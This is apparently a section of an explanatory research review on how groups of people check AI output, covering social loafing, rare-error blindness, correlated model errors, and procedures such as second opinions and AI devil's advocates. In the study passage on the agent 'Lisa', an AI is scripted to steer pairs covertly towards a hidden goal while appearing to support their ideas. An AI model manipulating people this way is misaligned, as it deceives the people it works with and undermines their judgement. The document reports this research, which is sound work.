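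Cymek then tested whether this would happen without the extra tasks. In two experiments in 2024, people searched 320 grainy images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, and some images contained an F as a decoy. Participants moved the mouse over the blurred images to sharpen a small area at a time, which let Cymek record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

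Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment: 20 worked alone, 19 as first inspectors and 21 as second inspectors. The unblinded experiment had 57 people, with 19 in each role. Cymek showed the second inspectors in this experiment scripted marks, presented as their partner's. The marks showed every E in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

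| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of image inspected | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: letters found per quarter, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Unblinded: share of image inspected | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Unblinded: letters found in last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
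| Unblinded: false alarms in whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

In the blinded experiment, pairs showed no sign of loafing. They found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone. That is more than the roughly 64% expected if two people each searched as well as the average lone inspector and missed letters independently. Pairs also made more false alarms, 3.00 per session compared with 1.60 for people working alone.

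In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not reliably less than people working alone, so there is no clear evidence that they loafed. First inspectors, who knew a partner would see their marks, searched a little longer than people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The pairs still found about twice as many letters as one person.

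Pairs therefore performed about the same whether or not the second person could see the first one's marks. That does not settle which method is better, because nobody in either experiment had a real partner, and Cymek combined separate people's records afterwards. A real first inspector would have missed more than half of the letters and made some false marks, and seeing those errors might have made the second inspector more careful. The second inspector could also have removed some of the false marks, so the pair's count of 4.28 false alarms may be too high.

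The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes similar results from two experiments by Corbett and Munneke, one on airport screening and one on mammograms. Combining two people's judgements greatly improved detection. Neither person knew they would be paired, so they had no reason to loaf, and the gain shows how much a second opinion helps when both people give their full effort.

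### Checking after a robot

When a person reviews an AI's work, the AI is the first checker and the person is the second. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied this arrangement with 42 students and an industrial robot arm called Panda. The students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that the robot appeared to have inspected and marked for defects. The experimenters had actually chosen the marks in advance.

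The robot marked the first three-quarters of the boards perfectly, then missed five of the last 24 defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, compared with 4.23 for students working alone. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak because each person had only five such defects to find.

The students with the robot seemed to work as hard as the others. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, spent about the same time on it and said that they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If so, an employer who monitors how long staff spend on each AI draft, or whether they scroll to the end, could miss the problem.

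If students had left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and student together would still have found about 98% of the defects, compared with 80% for students working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the average student found 3.3 of the other five. As with the flight simulator's aid, the machine's help outweighed the mistakes people missed because of it.

The table shows how far each of the main experiments is from a pair of people checking a modern AI system.

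| Experiment | What people checked | Did two people do better than one? |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | A simple automated alarm | No |
| Cymek and colleagues, chemical plant | A simulated control system that never failed | Slightly, but within the range of chance |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | A simulated control system with failures | Only when they expected individual feedback |
| Cymek, image search | Images, alone or with another person | Yes |
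| Cymek and colleagues, circuit boards | Images already marked by a supposed robot inspector | Not tested, as each person worked alone or with the robot |

Only the circuit-board experiment involved something like an AI inspector, and its marks followed a script. None of the experiments had two people check the kind of long, fluent text that chatbots write. Checking such text takes more knowledge and judgement than finding a letter E, so partners might be more likely to miss the same errors.

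### When people leave the checking to a partner

People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others, a long-established finding called social loafing. Skitka describes a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

*Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a summary by the open-research network FORRT, explains the main theory, the collective effort model. According to this model, people work hard in a group only to the extent that they expect their effort to lead to something they value. They ease off if nobody will recognise their contribution or if the result will be the same without it.

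A second check is especially vulnerable to this because it makes a difference only when the partner would have missed the error. Its value must therefore be multiplied by the chance that the partner would miss it. The insurance clerk's check, worth £1 without a colleague, is worth 50p if a colleague independently catches half of the errors, and 10p if the colleague catches 90%.

A second check is worth less to the employer when the first checker is excellent, so someone who eases off behind such a colleague isn't necessarily being lazy. But if both people check less because each expects the other to catch 90% of the AI's errors, soon neither will catch that many.

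The experiments suggest that being anonymous within a team can encourage loafing but is not enough on its own to cause it. In the control room, people loafed when the experimenters would judge only the team's result, and much less when they expected feedback on their own work. Participants in the blinded image search also knew that only their joint result counted, but they searched as hard as people working alone.

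People also seem more likely to slack off when they know their partner is reliable, especially when they can see it for themselves. The document checkers slacked off only when the first reviewer was good, and inspectors who saw a supposedly experienced colleague miss a third of the flaws did not slack off at all. Showing the second person the first one's results is therefore risky mainly when those results are good, because poor results show that there is something left to find.

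A heavy workload may make this worse. People who could see a reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone when they had two other tasks, but not clearly less when they had only one. The experiments also used different tasks and kinds of marks, so workload may not fully explain the difference. The workload explanation does fit the poor results from Skitka's crews and the chemical-plant pairs, who all had other work to do.

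Working with others can also increase effort. People often do simple, familiar tasks better around other people, and they sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner. Someone who suspects that a colleague approves the AI's drafts without checking them may read those drafts more closely.

People can also loaf by leaving the work to the AI. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, defines "algorithmic loafing" as mindlessly following a machine's recommendations instead of analysing them. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI agent in three screen layouts. The partner with stronger preferences reported less loafing in a layout called Roundtable than in the other two, while the other partner reported no difference. These are self-reports, which did not reveal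 the loafing in the chemical plant. If they are accurate, loafing depends partly on how designers present the AI.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss something that rarely appears. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it affects trained professionals such as airport baggage screeners. In breast screening, only about three to five women in 1,000 have cancer, so a radiologist may look at hundreds of normal images before seeing an abnormal one. After so many normal cases, people tend to answer that nothing is there.

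Adding a second person does not fully solve this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that when many people review similar material in which the target is rare, they all become biased towards saying it is absent. Their errors can then be correlated, and combining their answers will not average the bias away. Two colleagues who have reviewed months of accurate AI output may both expect the next output to be accurate too.

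AI errors become rarer as systems improve. If a system gets 5% of its outputs wrong at random, a batch of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one error. At 1%, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains none (0.99¹⁰⁰). Reviewers may also miss the errors that do occur, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot's mistakes came only after a long run of perfect marks.

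Better AI can still mean that fewer errors go uncaught, even if people get worse at catching them. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while each checker's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The AI then makes 100 errors instead of 500, and one checker misses 60 instead of 150. Missed errors fall by 60%, less than the 80% fall in errors the AI makes.

In this example, the second check loses most of its value when the error rate falls. At the higher error rate, an independent second checker would catch another 105 errors, or one for every 95 outputs reviewed. At the lower rate, it would catch 24, or one for every 417. Few people would stay alert through that many outputs without finding an error, and the calculation doesn't yet account for loafing.

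The amount of AI output may grow at the same time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that reviewers may have to check large amounts of AI-generated work quickly, which would make them more likely to miss mistakes. An organisation that can do only a limited number of second checks would gain more by using them where the AI still errs often or where a single mistake would cause serious harm.

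## How does AI change what group members say and know?

Two checkers catch fewer errors when they tend to miss the same ones. AI can make group members more likely to miss the same errors, even before they start checking. If everyone on a hiring committee has asked the same chatbot about a candidate, they arrive with the same facts and the same mistakes, so their discussion corrects fewer mistakes. An AI that joins the discussion can also change which facts people mention and how freely they disagree.

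Much of the evidence is about how people talk or feel, which may not affect how many of the AI's errors they accept. The clearest measurement of how often people accept errors comes from an experiment in which panels of AIs advised people working alone. People gave up right answers about twice as often when all the AIs agreed on a wrong answer as when one AI disagreed. In teams whose members held different information, some kinds of AI helped the team choose correctly, but those experiments did not measure how often teams accepted an AI's mistakes.

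### When everyone asks the same AI

A group can do better than its members because they know different things and make different mistakes. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied how AI advice affects this advantage. In their experiments, the advice made individuals more accurate but their choices more alike. It also reduced "unique human knowledge", which is what people know and the AI does not. When the researchers simulated groups from the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

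A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose each person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 80% right, and all their mistakes are independent. Each person then copies the AI's answer on a random 60% of questions and uses their own judgement on the rest. Individual accuracy rises to 76% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%). But on the questions the AI gets wrong, each person is now right only 28% of the time (0.4 × 70%), so the majority will usually be wrong too.

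| People voting | Majority right without AI | Majority right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |

The AI helps the group of three but harms the group of 11. Without AI, each extra voter adds an independent judgement, but with it, even a very large group is no more accurate than the AI, at 80%. Such a group could outvote the AI's mistakes only if members copied fewer than about 29% of its answers.

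Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, 2026) describe a similar pattern in Fügener and colleagues' work, in which smaller groups gain from AI while larger ones may lose. The problem may matter more, then, to a large forecasting panel than to two colleagues. The evidence of harm to groups comes from a simulation, in which members could not talk each other out of mistakes. Fügener and colleagues suggest tailoring the AI's advice to each person, which worked well for both individuals and crowds in their tests.

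Using chatbots from different companies may not give a group the same benefit, because their errors can be similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get its error. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step.

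If *n* equally good forecasters have no overall bias and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging cannot remove a bias they share.

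The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, so this measure gives a positive correlation even for forecasters who have never shared information. The figures for people also come from earlier research that used different questions.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because forecasts were generally moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the first forecasts made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. And the Metaculus crowd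 was much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of AI models deliberate on tasks such as reviewing research papers and forecasting sports results. Deliberation helped groups of different models, but not groups of copies of one model. People who have read the same chatbot answer are less alike than copies of a model, but they too may have less to learn from each other.

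### When several AIs agree

Agreement between advisers is good evidence only if they reach their answers independently. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right 93% of the time (0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³)). If they always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is still right only 70% of the time.

Tsuchiya and Baba measured how people respond to this kind of agreement. Their 348 participants each worked alone with a panel of AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases.

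The table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the majority's answer after starting with a different one.

| Task | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, one AI dissents | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, one AI dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Speed dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI on a panel dissented, people abandoned right answers about half as often as when the panel was unanimous. They also followed the majority far less often when it was right, so much of the change was a general reluctance to switch answers. People were poor at telling right majorities from wrong ones in both cases, with discrimination ranging from −9 to 11 points for unanimous panels and from 2 to 6 points for divided ones.

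Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels tended to be more accurate than the participants. The researchers also did not randomly assign which cases had a dissenting AI. The AIs agreed on some cases and disagreed on others, and the cases all three got wrong may have been especially misleading for people too. The dissenting AI may therefore have helped less than it appears to in the table.

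The evidence is weaker for one dissenter among five. People switched to the majority's answer less often in the reoffending task (38% against 67%) and the dating task (42% against 65%), but the income task showed no reliable difference. A lone dissenter did not reliably change how often people kept a right answer against a wrong majority in any of the three tasks. When the AIs split three to two, seeing their advice did not reliably improve accuracy.

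Three AIs led to better decisions than one in the income and dating tasks, but five brought no further benefit. When people worked in groups, they were also more willing to follow AIs that agreed with each other, as Gor and colleagues found with quiz teams.

The same thing could happen inside a human group. Three colleagues might each ask the same chatbot in private and bring its wrong answer to a meeting. A fourth colleague who has the right answer would then seem to face three independent opinions, although all three came from the chatbot. None of the experiments described here tested this situation, but the way people responded to unanimous panels suggests that the fourth colleague may well go along with the others.

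### Information that only one member has

Even without AI, groups often fail to use what their members know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which all members receive some of the same facts, but each also receives facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the best option only by combining these private facts. But members spend too much time discussing the facts they all have, stick to their first preferences and give more weight to information that someone else confirms.

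Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave a task like this to 81 teams with 215 members in total. Some teams worked without AI. Others had an extra member based on ChatGPT, which had either all the relevant information or, like the people, only part of it. Teams with a fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than teams without AI, but teams with a partly informed AI did not.

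One reason was that teams tended to trust the fully informed AI and mistrust the partly informed one. A team that dismisses a partly informed AI may lose useful facts, even though its mistrust looks like good judgement. A fully informed AI could also help a team whose members told each other nothing new, because it already had everyone's information. At work, an AI usually has only part of what a team knows, since people rarely type in everything they have learned about a client or a patient.

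An AI can also affect a discussion without having any of the facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone in the group could see four of them, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. Each member's private ratings pointed to a different candidate.

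Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer. It messaged either the whole group or each member privately.

| | No AI | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
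| Private facts mentioned about the right candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of facts everyone had, compared with no AI | – | 52% less | 38% less |

The repetition figures are adjusted for the number of messages each group sent and the number of different facts it discussed. Groups with shared messages revealed more private facts than groups without AI, though they still left most of them unsaid. They also repeated themselves less, but that difference could be due to chance. Groups with private messages repeated themselves less but did not reliably reveal more private facts. Either change could have helped groups choose correctly, but the experiment cannot show that it did.

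Some of the improvement may reflect more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and each form of facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote at least fourfold. A group with two right votes and one wrong one would become correct by persuading its third member. In a group leaning towards an AI's wrong answer, the same push towards agreement could silence the only person who disagreed.

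Participants preferred the shared facilitator, rating it reliably higher on seven of eight questions about how useful and pleasant it was. One person who received private messages disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". These ratings are weak evidence of whether people checked the information the AI gave them. Accuracy was the same with both versions.

### At the table or in a private room

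Córdova and colleagues' facilitator had no preferred outcome, but an AI can push for one. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, 18 pairs of people who already knew each other discussed three questions over video with a talking AI called Lisa. One question was how to use the limited space in a school on Mars. The researchers gave one partner a strong preference and the other a flexible one. They programmed Lisa to nudge the pair towards a third option, without telling either partner.

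Each pair tried three layouts. In the first, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during a lull. In the second, Lisa appeared at the edge of the screen and could only raise a hand until someone invited it in. In the third, Lisa was absent from the main call and could not hear the discussion, but each partner could talk to it alone in a private room.

Partners challenged Lisa's suggestions together, and one partner's scepticism often encouraged the other to ask questions too. But they also gave it extra chances to influence them by inviting it to speak when the conversation lagged and asking for its opinion even when they already agreed with each other. Some said they had treated it like a colleague or been politer to it because their partner was watching. "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans," one explained. Being watched can therefore make people less willing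 to challenge an AI, as well as less willing to copy it.

The layout with Lisa at the edge gave pairs more control, but they made little use of it. Most invited Lisa in sooner than they had planned, often because they were curious about its raised hand, and then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion. Sending it away could mean negotiating with their partner. Many of these discussions ended up much like those with Lisa at the table throughout.

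In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa and left if they disagreed. They usually came with a specific question and accepted a reply that seemed relevant and supported their idea. One participant asked about cooking as a way to build kinship. Lisa praised the idea, then suggested tracing each ingredient around the world, which suited its hidden goal of teaching students about global systems. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences but came back from their private rooms talking about trade. According to the researchers, people missed the persuasion because it looked like support for their own ideas.

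Privacy also made some discussions more combative. In one pair, both partners asked Lisa for help against the other, and one wanted an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". People tended to report back only what helped their case, and sometimes claimed Lisa's support when they may not have had it. A partner who hears only an edited version of the AI's answer has a harder time checking it. This may also partly explain why the student programmers felt less responsible for checking suggestions when each had a personal AI.

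The layout reliably affected how carefully people said they had judged Lisa's claims, but only among partners with strong preferences, as with loafing. In the table, *p* is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the layouts had no effect.

| Self-reported behaviour | Partner with strong preferences | Partner with flexible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Loafing | Lower with Lisa at the table than at the edge (*p* = 0.026) or in private (*p* = 0.045) | No reliable difference |
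| Judging whether Lisa's claims were valid | Higher with Lisa at the edge than at the table (*p* = 0.009) or in private (*p* = 0.012) | No reliable difference |
| Looking out for errors | Higher with Lisa at the edge than in private (*p* < 0.001) | No reliable difference |

The loafing result is uncertain. The paper reports a *p* of 0.046 for the overall comparison of the three layouts, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but its test statistic (5.76, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.056. The paper is also inconsistent about whether loafing with Lisa at the edge was closer to the level with her at the table or in private. The result on looking out for errors is much stronger, but it is still based on self-reports from 18 people.

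The researchers suggest that people who start with a firm view stay more alert. They also found that Lisa tended to side with the partner who had the stronger preference, so that partner sometimes held back to keep the discussion fair. One participant worried that a partner's ideas were "getting crowded out" by a person and an AI together. The partner with flexible preferences found discussions more mentally demanding when Lisa was at the table than at the edge.

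Participants' ratings of how much Lisa influenced their final decision did not differ reliably between layouts, but these ratings would not capture influence that participants didn't notice. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show which layout would lead a pair to accept the fewest errors.

### When people don't know that a member is an AI

The pairs who talked to Lisa knew it was an AI, even if they did not know its goal. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, did not tell participants that AI was involved. They studied 905 people in 572 groups of three, some of which had one or two AI members. Each group spent ten minutes in a text chat about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task. Everyone, human or AI, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The researchers made some AIs supportive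 and others contrarian.

Participants were poor at spotting the AIs. Contrarian AIs lowered the quality of the discussion, as rated by outsiders, and reduced psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being embarrassed or punished. Supportive AIs improved the quality of the discussion and did not affect psychological safety. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well people could identify the AIs.

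A dissenting AI helped in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, while contrarian AIs did harm in Yan and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Tsuchiya and Baba counted how often people gave up right answers after reading a set of short predictions. Yan and colleagues measured how people felt and how well they talked after ten minutes with a teammate that kept challenging them. A contrarian AI could help a group reject a wrong answer but also make its members less willing to raise their own doubts.

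Supportive AIs may carry the opposite risk, that a discussion goes smoothly because nobody questions a mistake. Lisa's private conversations suggest that an agreeable AI can steer people without their noticing.

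## Which procedures help a group catch AI errors?

A group can have a long, friendly discussion of an AI's answer without anyone questioning a mistake in it. Researchers have therefore tried adding a step that gives people something to compare with the AI's answer or gets them to state their disagreements.

The procedures tested so far have had modest results. Showing people someone else's opinion beside the AI's made them follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also reject more of its right ones. Groups with an AI devil's advocate that argued against the AI's advice were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. A system that voiced junior members' objections anonymously made them feel less safe. Having members write down their judgements privately is the simplest procedure, but none of these experiments tested it separately.

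| Procedure | What it adds | Cause of weak checking it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Another person's answer beside the AI's | People see no answer except the AI's |
| Devil's advocate | A person or AI who argues against the AI or the majority | Groups agree too soon |
| Anonymous voice | An AI that presents a member's objection as its own | Junior members fear contradicting senior ones |
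| Private judgements | A written verdict from everyone before anyone speaks | People go along with whoever speaks first |
| Display of differences | A chart or list of where members differ | Members don't realise that they disagree |

### A second opinion beside the AI's

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help*, had 428 online workers judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its verdict on each review and was right on 15 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw the verdict of another worker, who had judged the same review without AI. The second verdict came without reasons, and nobody could discuss it.

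The researchers chose these other workers by how often they agreed with the AI, which was about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12.0 points and under-reliance rose by 6.1, so discrimination improved by about six points. But because the AI was right 75% of the time, these changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.75 × 6.1 − 0.25 × 12.0). The measured change in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. At these rates, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time (12.0 ÷ (12.0 + 6.1)).

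The effect depended on whether the peer agreed with the AI about a given review. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often a typical participant would follow the AI on a typical review, for the peers who agreed most.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

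People became much less willing to follow the AI when a peer disagreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, but no more willing when a peer agreed. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often even if the peer had made the same mistake. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall level of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's quality, without working out who was right about each review.

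The gain in discrimination probably came from the peers' own knowledge. The peers who agreed most with the AI did so on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so their disagreement was a useful sign of an AI error. The peers who agreed least did so on 31% and 27%, so they were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet their opinions produced the largest fall in over-reliance, along with the largest rise in under-reliance. These peers would therefore look like the best advisers if only avoided AI errors were counted.

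A second experiment, with 516 people, found no reliable difference between second opinions labelled as a person's and those labelled as another AI's. Both labels were attached to the same human judgements, so this does not show that a real second AI would be as useful. In two of the four versions, second opinions reliably lowered accuracy.

A third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants decide when to see a second opinion. About a third of those with this option used it at least once. The researchers took 31 people who had asked for opinions from the peers who agreed most, and matched them with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that under-reliance was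 about 20% in both groups.

That is the best result for second opinions, because over-reliance fell without a matching rise in under-reliance. But people who ask for another opinion may already be more careful than others of the same age and education. Among everyone who had the option to ask, under-reliance rose and the fall in over-reliance could have been due to chance. Having the option to ask when in doubt did not slow decisions on average, whereas automatically showing opinions from peers who often disagreed with the AI did.

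### A devil's advocate in the group

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this job to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They formed 120 groups of two or three people, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each case had four steps:

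1. Each member made a private prediction.
2. The group saw the prediction of a separate AI.
3. Members discussed the case in a chatroom, in most groups with a devil's advocate.
4. Each member made a final prediction, and the majority decided.

The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the view most members started with. One version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that. An interactive version read every message and questioned any reason a member gave for siding with the view it was meant to challenge.

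Of the four versions of the devil's advocate tested, only the interactive one that challenged the AI improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with having no devil's advocate, and the result was borderline (*p* = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points for yes-or-no cases, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. Even if none of the four versions worked, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

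No version reliably reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from catching errors. Challenging the majority had no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance.

The devil's advocate also seemed to help least where the AI was weakest. The researchers had trained the AI without any examples of Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Accuracy improved mainly for the other defendants. The devil's advocate received the AI's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained it, so it had no basis for challenging the weaker predictions more strongly. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving it that information.

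Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, and enjoyed working together less. Members rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did, although their accuracy was the highest. A company that chose between these versions by staff preference might well drop the one that worked best.

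Some groups stopped listening to the devil's advocates, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". The advocates sometimes repeated themselves or asked about facts that were not in the defendant's profile, but they could also be useful. For example, one pointed out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile.

### Does pretend dissent persuade anyone?

Critics of using a devil's advocate argue that people can tell when someone is only playing a part. Chiang and colleagues cite 2001 research by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers suggesting that dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) adds that people assigned to the role can give superficial arguments, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. Other studies have found that devil's advocates improve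 group decisions, so the objection is mainly that real dissent would work better.

There is also a statistical reason to prefer real dissent. In the film-review experiment, the peers who agreed most with the AI objected to 18% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. If an AI is right 75% of the time, an objection from such a peer lowers the chance that it is right to about 57%:

(0.75 × 0.18) ÷ (0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.40) ≈ 0.57.

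A devil's advocate who objects to everything leaves the chance that the AI is right at 75%, because the objection would have come either way. Such objections can help only if the arguments are good or they prompt people to look again. Even a sincere objection should usually lead to a check rather than an immediate reversal, because in this calculation the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong.

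Using an AI as devil's advocate spares a colleague from being disliked, but the dissent still isn't sincere. The versions that challenged the majority failed, which fits the critics' view. However, AI advisers were more persuasive than human ones in Jones and colleagues' one-to-one conversations, so an AI's arguments are not necessarily weak. An AI may be easier to dismiss in a group, where other members can join in ignoring it. No experiment here compared an AI devil's advocate with a person who sincerely disagreed.

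The wording of a challenge may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that asked people working alone to reflect. "What if" questions led to the most over-reliance and questions about assumptions to the least.

### Letting an AI speak for a junior member

Sometimes a group already has a real dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a system for this situation. A junior member sends an objection privately to an AI, which rewords it and posts it in the group chat as its own view. When no one sends a private message, the AI posts an objection it has made up, so senior members can't tell whether any colleague disagrees with them.

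*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 24 groups, each made up of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards safe options and juniors towards bold ones. Juniors believed their pay depended partly on the seniors' opinion of them. Every group made one decision without AI. For the other, some groups had an AI that raised only its own objections, and some had one that also relayed the junior's objections.

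| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own objections | AI's and junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Several juniors had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI, but saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The AI posted only after every eight messages, so a junior's point could arrive too late. Across all conditions, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

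These juniors really did disagree, but the seniors did not know that the private channel existed or that a person was behind the disagreement. Hiding the source protected the junior, but it also made the dissent less persuasive, because the seniors could not tell that someone actually held the view. If they had known that some of the AI's messages came from a colleague, they might have taken the messages more seriously, but they might also have guessed which ones were the colleague's.

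Juniors reported better results when the AI raised its own objections. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), such objections also raised satisfaction but didn't reliably change how safe people felt to speak. Neither experiment had right answers or AI advice to check, so greater satisfaction doesn't mean that groups would catch more errors. Anonymous objections might work better when a report contains a false figure, because a junior could attach the correct source and seniors could check it without needing to know who found it.

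### Private judgements before discussion

Having everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks takes less effort and still finds real dissent. The group then reveals all the verdicts at once and discusses the ones that differ. This protects people from pressure to agree with the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba cite a classic experiment by Solomon Asch in which everyone around the participant gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Participants went along with that answer 37% of the time on average.

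Group members who write down their verdicts before any discussion avoid influencing each other. If they also write before seeing the AI's answer, they avoid its influence too. For a prediction or a diagnosis, a team can choose to write before or after seeing the answer. People checking an AI-written report have to read it first, so they can only avoid influencing each other.

Every group in the devil's advocate and puzzle experiments made private judgements, so neither experiment can show whether making them helps groups catch AI errors. The quiz teams agreed on a team answer first instead of writing private ones.

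Suppose each of three people independently has a 40% chance of spotting a false claim. At least one of them will mark it false in their written verdict 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but in more than half of those cases only one will. A majority vote would therefore reject the claim 35% of the time, which is worse than one person working alone. The team should instead check the source whenever anyone objects, and decide only after that.

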